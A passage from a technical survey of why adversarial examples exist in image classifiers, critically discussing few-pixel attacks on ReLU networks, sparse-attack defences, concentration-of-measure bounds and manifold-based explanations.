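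Two other papers from 2026 address related questions. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack on agents that act on camera images using a learned model of their surroundings. It builds a small subspace from the gradients of the agent's critic, the component that estimates how well things are going, and uses a random basis as a comparison. This extends the idea of an aligned subspace beyond image classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varies the image resolution, and so d, and lets the attacker use every dimension. On one dataset, the mean squared change per coordinate needed for a wrong label fell from 0.00067 at 64 pixels a side to 0.00004 at 400. Because the number of coordinates grew 39-fold, the L2 length of the change rose by about 60%. Whether robustness appears to rise or fall with d can therefore depend on the measure, and results about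 d provide little evidence about what happens when m shrinks at a fixed d.

### What a good fit leaves open

The linear laws accurately predict the typical length of the shortest change in a random subspace and how success rates shift when the subspace shrinks. This requires the boundary to behave, on average, like a plane over the distances these attacks cover. At m = 0.01d, the attacks extend about ten boundary distances sideways. Even if curvature caused the whole 4% excess that Fawzi and colleagues measured on the ImageNet networks, the boundary would bend away from the input with an average radius of curvature of about 1,350 boundary distances.

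Tests in random subspaces can miss strong curvature in a few directions. A random sideways direction mixes all d − 1 directions along the surface, so the curvature the attacker meets is close to the mean of all the principal curvatures. Suppose a boundary in 3,072 dimensions bends away from the input in three directions, with a radius equal to the boundary distance, and is flat in the other 3,068. It misses the condition of Fawzi and colleagues by a factor of 500. Yet its mean curvature is only about a thousandth of its largest, and in a random subspace with m = 0.01d the shortest change would be around 5% longer than for a flat boundary. That is hardly more than the excess they measured, and smaller than the variation between images.

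Bends of opposite sign are even harder to detect, because they can cancel out, as on a saddle. Pooling results across images can hide bends in a similar way, since a boundary that bends towards some inputs and away from others can give the same overall success rate as a flat one. These experiments also provide no evidence about parts of the boundary that the attacks never reached.

Random subspaces are therefore useful for measuring typical flatness but poorly suited to finding exceptions. Researchers can look for sharp bends directly by measuring curvature in individual directions. An attacker who chooses which coordinates to change can also seek out the few directions whose effect a random draw dilutes, so the √(d/m) law does not set a lower bound on the number of pixels such an attacker needs.

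## Why a few coordinates can suffice in piecewise linear networks

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who can choose which coordinates to change needs to change only about as many as there are classes, whatever the depth of the network. Their proposal concerns the hard task of producing a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

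The argument covers networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so the network is piecewise linear. The argument starts with flat boundaries and a count of sign patterns, then moves to a procedure for steering a network's scores. Input coordinates may take any real value throughout, and much of the result depends on this.

### Moving between cells

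Suppose h hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces of dimension d − 1, divide the d-dimensional input space into cells. Each hyperplane has a positive and a negative side, so a list of h signs identifies a cell. Twenty hyperplanes can create more than a million cells, and one class may include many scattered cells. The attacker starts at a point x in one cell and tries to reach another cell by changing at most k coordinates.

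Let the hyperplanes be Mx + b = 0, where M has one row per hyperplane and one column per coordinate. Raising coordinate j by one unit adds column j of M to Mx + b. Shamir and colleagues prove that k coordinates are enough to reach a target cell if some linear combination of at most k columns has that cell's signs. If δ is the change in x that produces this combination, adding cδ to x gives (Mx + b) + c·Mδ, and the second term determines every sign once c is large enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the attacker doesn't have to push x away from a hyperplane if x is already on the correct side.

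Some arrangements of hyperplanes require changing every coordinate to move from one cell to another. For example, if every coordinate is below 1 in the first cell and above 2 in the second, all d coordinates must change, but this arrangement takes 2d hyperplanes. Shamir and colleagues study the typical case with far fewer hyperplanes, modeling M as a random matrix whose entries are equally likely to be positive or negative.

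With k = 1, a single column must have the right signs. There are 2^h possible sign patterns, so for h = 20 the input needs about a million coordinates before a match is likely.

With k = 2, the attacker can mix two columns in any proportion, and the possible mixtures correspond to directions around a circle. Each of the h values changes sign twice around the circle, so the circle passes through 2h patterns, provided no two values change sign at the same place. The d(d − 1)/2 pairs of columns together give about d²h patterns, counting repeats. Setting this equal to 2^h gives d ≈ √(2^h/h). For h = 20, that is about 230, down from a million.

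For larger k, a combination of k columns can reach roughly h^(k−1) patterns, and the same count gives

d > 2^(h/k) / h^((k−1)/k).

This formula leaves out constant factors, which matter when the numbers are small. For h = 20 and k = 3 it gives 14, while the exact counts give about 27.

Shamir and colleagues prove the condition for moving between cells and the count of 2h patterns per pair. The bound on d is heuristic because it assumes that different sets of columns reach patterns independently. They tested this independence assumption on a random matrix with h = 20 and d = 250. All the pairs together covered about 35% of the possible sign patterns, compared with about 70% expected under independence.

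They attribute the gap to slight correlations, since all the pairs that share a column pass through that column's own pattern. The 249 pairs containing a given column also crowd into nearby patterns, passing 498 times through the 20 patterns that differ from the column's own in exactly one sign. Coverage climbs quickly towards 100% as d grows beyond 250, so the bound gives about the right size. At d = 250, though, most target cells fail the condition, so "typically suffices" is too generous.

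Once k reaches h, the attacker can produce any h values by combining the h chosen columns, provided the square matrix they form is invertible. The construction for neural networks applies this fact to the K scores.

### Steering the scores of a network

The attack starts with an input x and any other input y that already has the target label, even if y looks nothing like x. As a point moves along the straight line from x to y, its K scores trace a path through K-dimensional score space. The path consists of straight segments, with a corner wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The attacker holds all but K coordinates of x fixed and tries to move the scores along the same path by changing only those K.

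Inside one linear region, a K × K matrix describes how the scores respond to the free coordinates. If the matrix is invertible, exactly one direction of change in those coordinates moves the scores along the path to y's scores. The attacker follows that direction until the path turns or the input enters a new region, then computes the new direction and continues. If the attacker reaches the end of the path, the resulting input has the same K scores as y, and therefore the same label, but differs from x in at most K coordinates.

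The attacker can get stuck at the edge of a region. Consider the score |x₁| + x₂, which a ReLU network can compute because |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁). The attacker starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the score is 1, and wants a score of −5. If only x₁ is free, lowering it to 0 brings the score down to 0. Past that point, the new region has a different matrix, and the attacker would have to raise x₁ to lower the score, which leads back to the edge. Shamir and colleagues call this a reflection.

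Freeing x₂ as well solves the problem here. In general, with K + 1 free coordinates, the points that would give the desired scores under the new region's formula form a line instead of a single point. Unless that line runs parallel to the edge, part of it lies on the far side, and the attacker can move toward a point there, which explains the figure of K + 1.

The route may take thousands of steps, but every step alters the same K + 1 coordinates, so the L0 size of the total change never exceeds K + 1, however far those coordinates move. The labels along the route don't matter, because only the final input is given to the network. The L2 size has no such limit, and a thousand steps of length 0.1 in roughly the same direction take the input about 100 units away. Shamir and colleagues therefore limit their claim to L0 and leave open whether another argument could work for L2.

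### Gaps in the construction

The procedure needs an invertible matrix in every region it enters. Shamir and colleagues argue that a random matrix is almost never singular and that a network has only finitely many regions. But a network's structure restricts the matrices it can produce. With one hidden layer, the input affects the scores only through the units that are on, so if fewer than K units are on, the matrix is singular for every choice of weights.

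A deeper gap is that changing only K + 1 coordinates of x may not be enough to produce the scores on the path. Shamir and colleagues point out that every score vector on the path comes from some real input. But those inputs lie on the line from x to y and may differ from x in all d coordinates.

The score |x₁| + |x₂| + x₃ cannot fall below 0 when x₃ is frozen at 0, even though the attacker has two free coordinates for one score, as the construction requires. Changing x₃ could bring the score to −5. With x₃ frozen, path-following would approach zero in ever shorter steps, which Shamir and colleagues call a soft failure. They suggest using the spare coordinate and some randomness to get around such points, but no route works in this example. They list as an open question whether soft failures can be ruled out.

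*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and as many inputs as outputs. If all the weights leading into one output are positive, that output can never fall below its constant term. Networks with unreachable outputs therefore fill a positive volume of the space of possible weights. Freezing all but K coordinates turns a one-hidden-layer classifier into a network with K inputs and K outputs, so K free coordinates are not guaranteed to reach every score vector. The theorem doesn't show that such failures are common, since several hundred weights with random signs would almost never all be positive.

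### Eleven pixels on handwritten digits

Shamir and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, which has d = 784 and K = 10. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 256 units to 95.72% test accuracy. They then allowed only the 11 pixels with the highest variance across the training images to change, and did 1,000 randomised runs, stopping any run that left the score path or exceeded 2,000 steps.

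Many runs did not converge, but the successful ones made the network classify an image of a 7 as each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 pixels every time. When the target was a 3, all ten scores matched their targets to two decimal places. No run succeeded with 10 pixels.

This shows that the procedure can work on a real trained network, but it is weak evidence for K + 1 as a general rule because it covers only one small network and one starting digit, with no success rate across the test set. The failure with 10 pixels is consistent with the account of reflections, but the search could have missed a solution. The procedure also does not constrain pixels to the range of a real image.

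Copying a whole score vector is also far more than a label change requires. To turn the 7 into a 3, the attacker only had to raise the score for 3 above the other nine, and a large set of score vectors satisfies those inequalities. Even copying the target's probabilities imposes only K − 1 conditions, not K, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. K + 1 is therefore an estimate for one demanding method, and the minimum L0 change may be much smaller.

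### What unlimited pixel values contribute

Changing a single unbounded coordinate can move an input across a two-class linear boundary, and it can often produce a chosen label among K classes too. Raising the coordinate far enough makes a linear classifier predict the class with the largest weight on it, and lowering it far enough makes the classifier predict the class with the smallest. With ten classes and random weights, a given target class has the largest or smallest weight on about a fifth of the coordinates. For such a classifier on MNIST, an attacker could produce the target label by changing any one of roughly 157 pixels.

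Much the same happens in ReLU networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that an input multiplied by an ever larger number eventually enters one linear region and never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Under a mild condition on the weights, the network's confidence in a single class then approaches 100% for almost every starting input.

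The geometric step also applies to an attacker who moves one coordinate and holds the rest fixed. In the last linear region along that line, the scores change at constant rates, so one class usually ends up with the highest score. An MNIST image has 784 pixels that can each move in two directions, so the attacker has 1,568 chances to find a different top class. Hein and colleagues stress that their theorem needs an unbounded domain and does not apply directly to images, whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The behaviour far from the data also depends partly on the network's design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones there.

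The number of coordinates a sparse attacker must change depends heavily on the limits on pixel values. In the earlier linear example, where every weight had size 0.01, the attacker had to change 97 coordinates by their full range to match the effect of the dense change. If that range were a hundred times larger, one coordinate would be enough.

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) makes nearly this comparison on trained networks. Its attack adds black and white specks to an image until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the wrong label. For a five-layer ReLU network on MNIST, the median number of changed pixels was 13 when pixel values stayed within the normal range and 1 when they could be a hundred times as large. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the medians were 3 and 2.

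These medians are upper estimates because the attack is greedy, and any wrong label counts as a success. Even so, much of the apparent robustness on MNIST came from the limited pixel range, since the median fell from 13 pixels to 1 when the limit was removed. The median of 13 is close to K + 1 = 11, but the construction ignores the pixel range, and the median of 1 was measured under conditions closer to its assumptions. On CIFAR-10, three pixels were already enough within the normal range, so unlimited values cannot be the main reason that few-pixel attacks work on that network.

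A ReLU network can also enforce the pixel range itself. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) returns x when x is between 0 and 1, 0 when x is lower, and 1 when x is higher. Adding two layers that apply this function to each pixel leaves the network's output on ordinary images unchanged but makes a pixel value of 1,000 equivalent to 1. The new network is still piecewise linear and has the same K classes, but its scores no longer depend on the free pixels once those pixels leave the normal range, so the matrix that the attacker needs to invert contains only zeros. Piecewise linearity and the number of classes therefore do not by themselves determine how many coordinates an attacker needs.

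### Can adversarial training remove sparse examples?

Shamir and colleagues conjecture that a defence will not eliminate targeted adversarial examples that change only a few coordinates if it keeps the network piecewise linear and the number of classes the same. They apply this to adversarial training, and their closing questions present as a result of their analysis the claim that such training "should have no effect on the existence of adversarial examples". They did not test an adversarially trained network.

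The conjecture is plausible for ordinary networks with unbounded inputs. It can't hold for every piecewise linear network if "few" means about K + 1, because a network can clip its own inputs. It also has little bearing on the purpose of adversarial training, which can succeed within its perturbation budget even if adversarial examples exist outside it.

Later work on sparse attacks produced a more practical exception. *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) cites Shamir and colleagues as having shown that any piecewise linear classifier "completely fails" against L0 attacks. The paper's own method contradicts this reading. Delgosha and colleagues had developed the method in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) for normally distributed data, where the best classifier without an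 attacker is linear.

The method, truncation, discards the k largest and k smallest products of weight and coordinate before a linear classifier sums the rest. If the attacker has altered at most k coordinates, every remaining product lies between the smallest and largest of the unaltered ones, so even an enormous pixel value has limited influence. Sorting and discarding are piecewise linear operations, so a truncated linear classifier is also piecewise linear. For a two-class model with normal noise, where K + 1 is only 3, Delgosha and colleagues prove that truncation removes almost the entire effect of an attacker who changes fewer than about √d coordinates, as d grows.

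Shamir and colleagues themselves made exceptions to the conjecture for random noise added to the input and for image filters such as the median filter. They exempted the filters on the grounds that most are discontinuous. But the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, is continuous and piecewise linear, and it resists a few extreme values much as truncation does. It is better read as a counterexample to the conjecture.

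Beliaev and colleagues combined truncation with adversarial training and tested both on neural networks. Their training attack searched at random for up to 10 pixels to change, with a pixel range so wide that it hardly constrained the search. Consistent with the conjecture, adversarial training alone did not help the ordinary MNIST network, whose accuracy under attack stayed at zero even when the attacker could change only one pixel.

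They then trained a version whose first layer discarded the 10 largest and 10 smallest products in each sum. It classified 98.7% of unaltered images correctly. When an attack could query the network 5,000 times, accuracy was 93% with 3 changed pixels, 82% with 5 and 59% with 8. With the specks-and-restore attack at a hundred times the normal range, the median number of changed pixels rose from 1 to 17. Both networks are piecewise linear and have ten classes, so changing the architecture can make sparse attacks much harder without altering either property.

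The accuracy figures are upper bounds, because a longer search might find more errors. Accuracy against 8 changed pixels fell from 86% to 59% as the query limit rose from 300 to 5,000. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone had some effect. VGG kept 40% accuracy against 3 changed pixels, and adding truncation raised this to 68%. Three years later, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proposed a faster way to train against such attacks.

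*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) later returned to adversarial training with a different model, which uses L2 distance and keeps inputs between 0 and 1. In this model, the boundary lies close to the thin surface that contains natural images, with a shallow dimple around each group of training images. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, so adversarial examples still exist but lie farther from the images. The earlier argument does not capture this increase in distance because it counts only how many coordinates change.

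Most adversarial training uses an L∞ budget, and its effect on a few-pixel attacker is harder to predict. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training with an L∞ budget concentrated the network's slopes on fewer coordinates and lowered their L1 norm. Training with an L2 budget did not increase this concentration. By the dual-exponent formula, a lower L1 norm puts the boundary farther away in L∞. But the largest individual slopes, which matter most to a few-pixel attacker, can remain high while the total falls. An L∞ defence could therefore leave a few-pixel attack almost as effective as before, even when pixel values must stay within the normal range.

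## Arguments from the distribution of the data

The explanations so far start from the classifier's slopes, its linear pieces and the bends in its boundary. Other arguments start from the inputs and are meant to show that every classifier must have a boundary close to most of them. These arguments rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions, most of the volume or probability lies close to any set that isn't too small.

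### Two concentric spheres

As in the derivation of the √(d/m) law, any one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 is typically about 1/√d in size. Most of a high-dimensional sphere therefore lies close to its equator, whichever point we call the pole. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface. The edge of that cap is 78 degrees from the equator on an ordinary globe, but only about 6 degrees from it in 500 dimensions, where a typical point has to move only about 0.1 to reach the cap.

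For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from typical points on the sphere when they form a cap. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to show that the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly z/√d. Here d is the dimension, and z is chosen so that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean with probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33.

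"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies a dataset of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, where the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. Gilmer et al. trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million new ones. A gradient search still found errors, even though it returned to its starting sphere after every step to keep the true label unchanged. The average distance to an error on the inner sphere was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. For any model with an error rate of one in ten million on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23.

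They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure an error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for that rate. At this limit, in 500 dimensions, increasing the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 requires cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

One of the designs squares its hidden units, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid, Σαᵢyᵢ² = 1, where y is the input in rotated coordinates. The classifier is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, more than 300 of them lay outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the sum depends on the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too large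 offset those that are too small. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients. With unlimited training data, the same design learned a perfect boundary, so the geometry of the spheres doesn't make errors unavoidable.

Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set containing 1% of MNIST's handwritten digits by cutting off one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so a much more robust classifier with the same error rate is at least geometrically possible.

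### The unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, move the argument to the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. They describe each class by its probability density and write U for the highest value of that density. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 10 for a class spread evenly over a tenth of it. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. With probability at least

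1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random member of that class either has the wrong label already or lies within L2 distance ε of a different one. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 0.993. For small colour images, with d = 3,072, the diagonal of the cube is about 55, so a change of length 1 is small by comparison. But U = 1 is only an illustration, because classes that each fill the whole cube overlap completely and no classifier could tell them apart. If ten separate classes share the cube equally, U = 10 and the lower bound at ε = 1 drops to 0.93.

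The dimension d doesn't appear in the formula. A cut through the centre of the unit cube, at right angles to the main diagonal, shows why. The signed distance of a uniformly random point from the cut is the sum of its coordinates minus d/2, divided by √d. The sum has a standard deviation of √(d/12), so the distance has a standard deviation of about 0.29 in every dimension, even though the diagonal gets longer as d grows. A change of length 1 is therefore always about 3.5 standard deviations.

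The proof shows that no other way of dividing the cube does much better. It starts from normally distributed points, for which a region bounded by a flat cut leaves the most points out of reach among regions of equal probability. It then maps each coordinate into the range from 0 to 1 so that the distribution becomes uniform. This map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.5, so a step of ε in the cube corresponds to a step of at least 2.5ε between the original points. This limits the volume that stays out of reach, and multiplying that limit by U limits the share of the class that stays out of reach.

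The same theorem is nearly vacuous for L∞ budgets, and Shafahi and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent. For example, if a classifier's label depends only on whether x₁ exceeds ½, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can change the label only where x₁ is within 8/255 of ½, which leaves 94% of the cube safe.

### Changes to about √d coordinates

For sparse changes, Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound. With the same assumptions, changing at most k coordinates is enough with probability at least

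1 − 2U·exp(−k²/d),

and the changed coordinates stay between 0 and 1. With d = 3,072 and U = 1, the bound is negative until k reaches 47 and passes 99% at k = 128.

The order √d cannot be improved for classifiers in general. One example is a classifier that returns one label if a majority of coordinates exceed ½ and the other label if not. For a random input, the number of coordinates above ½ has a standard deviation of √d/2, or about 28, and an attacker must change about 22 coordinates on average to change the label. The theorem therefore can't explain attacks that change only a few coordinates. The number of changes it gives is also much larger than the K + 1 needed in the piecewise linear construction, although that argument allowed unlimited pixel values.

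Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, derive the same order from the classifier's existing errors. One of their results covers any product distribution, in which the coordinates are independent but need not be uniformly distributed. It measures changes by Hamming distance, the number of changed coordinates, which is the same as L0 distance. If a set has probability p, the inputs within k changes of it have probability at least 1 − exp(−k²/d)/p. When the set is the 1% of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, this bound implies that an attacker who may change 169 of 3,072 coordinates can raise the error rate to at least 99%.

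*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) strengthens this by showing that, for product distributions, an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time. A proof that a change exists doesn't by itself give the attacker a practical way to find it.

Mahloujifar and colleagues count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier labels it wrongly, so a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples under their definition. Shafahi and colleagues count any change away from the original class, so their theorem applies even to a perfect classifier. In that case the result is less alarming than it sounds, because an input that crosses a perfect classifier's boundary has also changed its true label.

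### When each class occupies a tiny volume

Natural images are not evenly spread, and their pixels are not independent. Shamir and colleagues object that concentration arguments rely on most points in a high-dimensional region lying near its edge. If natural images all lie near the centre of their region, far from any boundary, these arguments don't explain why small changes alter their labels.

This problem appears in the density limit U, which is large when a class occupies a small volume. Suppose a class fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.9. In 3,072 dimensions its volume is 0.9³⁰⁷², so U is about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰. The L2 guarantee then stays below zero until ε reaches about 10, equivalent to changing every coordinate by more than 45 brightness steps. If the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little random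 noise, which makes U finite, but U is still enormous when the noise is small.

"Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?" uses "big MNIST", in which a b × b block of identical pixels replaces each pixel of a digit, to show that dimension alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be. An L2 change of length ε in the small image becomes one of length bε in the large image. Conversely, averaging the blocks turns any change of length bε in the large image into a change no longer than ε in the small one. Relative to the larger scale, the best achievable robustness is therefore unchanged. Ordinary networks still became much easier to attack on the enlarged digits, which must reflect a weakness of training. With adversarial training, the length of the change needed to fool the network doubled each time the image width doubled, as this scaling result predicts for the best classifiers.

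Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST, enlarged to 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that U is smaller for CIFAR-10 because its photographs are more varied and less concentrated. This is plausible, but nobody can compute U for real photographs, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

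Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial examples might be avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, at a rate that depends on the perturbation budget. A class is localised with rate a if a set of volume at most C·exp(−ad), for some constant C, contains all but a small share b of the class's probability.

This condition comes from the cube calculation. If a classifier assigns a label to at most half the cube, the safe part of that region, where no L2 change of length ε can alter the label, has volume at most exp(−πε²). If the budget allows a fixed average change per coordinate, ε² grows in proportion to d, so the safe volume shrinks exponentially. For a class to be mostly safe, most of it has to lie inside that volume.

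Small volume alone does not guarantee robustness. Two classes on parallel sheets a thousandth of a unit apart would each have almost no volume, yet every classifier would be fragile. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore also requires separation. If small sets contain most of each class and lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier can label each input by the nearest set, and no change shorter than ε will alter the label of an input inside one of them. The concentric spheres satisfy this condition because they have zero volume and a gap of 0.3. No change shorter than 0.15 can move a point on either sphere across a boundary halfway between them.

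### The same images at several resolutions

Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real image classes are localised and whether attacks become easier as the input dimension d grows. They shrank each high-resolution image to several sizes, which changed d but kept the subject the same. Their datasets were VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB, where the classifier must identify which of ten AI generators made each image.

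One measure of localisation is λ = −ln(volume)/d, where the volume is that of a box around each class, aligned with the class's main directions of variation, and d is the number of dimensions. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, which means the geometric mean width of the box fell from 45% of the pixel range to about 5%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, so a finer grid adds many directions in which the images barely vary.

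Shafahi and colleagues' bound is useless at these values because it becomes informative only when the mean squared change per coordinate exceeds roughly λ/π, which is 0.58 for VegSeed at 64 pixels. Two images of random noise differ by only about 0.17, and the attack on the most robust VegSeed network at that size needed a change of less than 0.001.

The localisation estimates are rough. Fitting a box in 27,648 dimensions takes more than 27,648 images, so Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, and a box around 100 versions of every original could be much smaller than the true class. Boxes around whole datasets also shrank, to a λ of 2.31 for VegSeed at 96 pixels. Much of the localisation is therefore a property of photographs in general and doesn't show that the classes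 are well separated.

For the attacks they trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four types of training or defence, the three datasets and four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side (12,288 to 480,000 dimensions). For each dataset and resolution, they selected the network that was hardest to attack and recorded the mean squared change sufficient for attacks to succeed on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The selected network was adversarially trained in eleven of the twelve cases. The table gives average class λ and the results for these networks. The L2 lengths follow from the mean squared changes, and the last column compares targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label, with untargeted ones.

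| Dataset | λ, 32 → 96 pixels | Mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 → 400 pixels | Targeted ÷ untargeted mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 → 2.91 | 0.00067 → 0.000043 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 3.82 → 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 → 2.27 | 0.00032 → 0.000057 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 3.56 → 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 → 2.70 | 0.000071 → 0.0000033 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 3.46 → 3.90 |

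The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to 22, so by this measure attacks became easier even as the classes became more localised. The L2 length, however, rose on all three datasets, including VegSeed from the earlier example. Mean squared change better indicates how visible a change is, but a theorem about L2 distance concerns the L2 length.

Big MNIST can help test whether the images themselves forced the drop. A 256-pixel image can be classified by averaging each 4 × 4 block and giving the result to the 64-pixel classifier. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker on VegSeed would need at least the mean squared change that fools the 64-pixel network, about nine times what fooled the best 256-pixel network. The combined classifier would have the lower accuracy that usually comes with small images, and block averaging may not match the original resizing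 exactly. Even so, the distribution of the images seems unlikely to have forced a ninefold drop, since this simple classifier would avoid it. The networks, or the way they learn to use fine detail, probably account for much of the drop.

Goradel and colleagues also extend the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every label occupies at least a fraction V of the cube, reaching a chosen label requires at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) of extra L2 length, which is 0.93 for 15 equal regions. This extra length doesn't grow with d, so it becomes negligible relative to a budget that grows with √d. The proof needs the same limit on density as the original theorem, so localisation undermines it too.

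In the experiments, the difference in mean squared change between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank on every dataset between 64 and 400 pixels. The ratio also fell on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it dropped to 2.27 at 128 pixels and then rose to 3.90, which Goradel and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of measuring ratios between very small changes. For the hardest target label on ResynthDB, even the difference rose slightly from 256 to 400 pixels. Mean squared change reflects visible distortion. In L2 distance, the average gap narrowed only on VegSeed, from 2.7 to 2.3, and widened from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB.

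They think the trend could come mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data, or specific properties of deep networks, but their experiments don't separate these possibilities.

### Boundaries that run alongside the data

If images occupy a thin region of the cube, most directions lead out of it, and classifying the images correctly does little to constrain the classifier elsewhere. Suppose one class sits at (1, 0) and another at (−1, 0), so the data vary only in the first coordinate. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both classify these points correctly. The boundary of the first is at distance 1 from each point, while the boundary of the second is nearly parallel to the line through the data and only about 0.1 away from each point.

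Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that adversarial examples arise where the boundary lies close to the surface that contains the data. The dimpled manifold model of Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel adds an account of how training produces such a boundary, assuming that the surface is smooth and has far fewer dimensions than the input space. In this model, training first brings the boundary close to the surface, then bends it gently so that images of different classes lie on opposite sides. Shallow dimples are enough to fit the training images, so training does little to make the boundary steeper. An attacker can therefore cross it with a short step almost perpendicular to the surface.

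Gilmer and colleagues showed that such a boundary is possible for MNIST digits. They placed a second hypothetical error set in a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The set contained about 0.01% of the distribution, yet the average digit was only 0.084 away from it. A network could have a boundary like the plane they used and lose almost no accuracy, although the plane did not come from a trained network.

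"Adversarial Spheres" found errors using a search that never left the sphere, which is evidence against any claim that adversarial examples must lie off the data surface. But a sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface with only one direction leading off it, so it is a poor test of an explanation based on thin surfaces with thousands of such directions. For photographs, nobody has an exact description of the surface, so researchers have to approximate it with another learned model. Whether a change counts as "off the surface" then depends partly on the approximation.

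Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) give a rigorous version of this argument for a simple case in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They assume all the data lie exactly in a linear subspace of dimension ℓ, and that gradient methods train a network with one hidden layer from random starting weights. The gradient for each hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the data subspace. The component of those weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

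These leftovers give the network a steep slope in directions outside the data subspace. Suppose there are h hidden units with starting weights of variance 1/d and output weights of ±1/√h. If half the units are active at an input and ℓ is a tenth of d, the slope off the subspace has a length of about √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67. To a linear approximation, a step of length 4.5 or so along this slope can cancel a score of 3. For comparison, an input whose coordinates have a typical size of 1 has a length of about 55 when d = 3,072. A full proof also has to bound the effect of units that switch on or off during the step.

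Melamed and colleagues analyse two remedies suggested by this mechanism. Smaller starting weights reduce the leftover slope in proportion. L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, shrinks the leftover parts of the weights because fitting the data produces no gradient there to counteract the pull.

The theorem is convincing within its assumptions, but real images fit them only loosely. A curved surface of low dimension can spread over nearly all the directions of the input space, and the gradients would then affect most of the weights. Networks trained with L2 regularisation also remain vulnerable in practice. The theorem's explanation also fits poorly with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained from different starting weights. If leftover random starting weights were the main cause, two such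 networks would have nearly perpendicular slopes off the subspace, and their adversarial examples would seldom transfer.

### Changes that leave the true label intact

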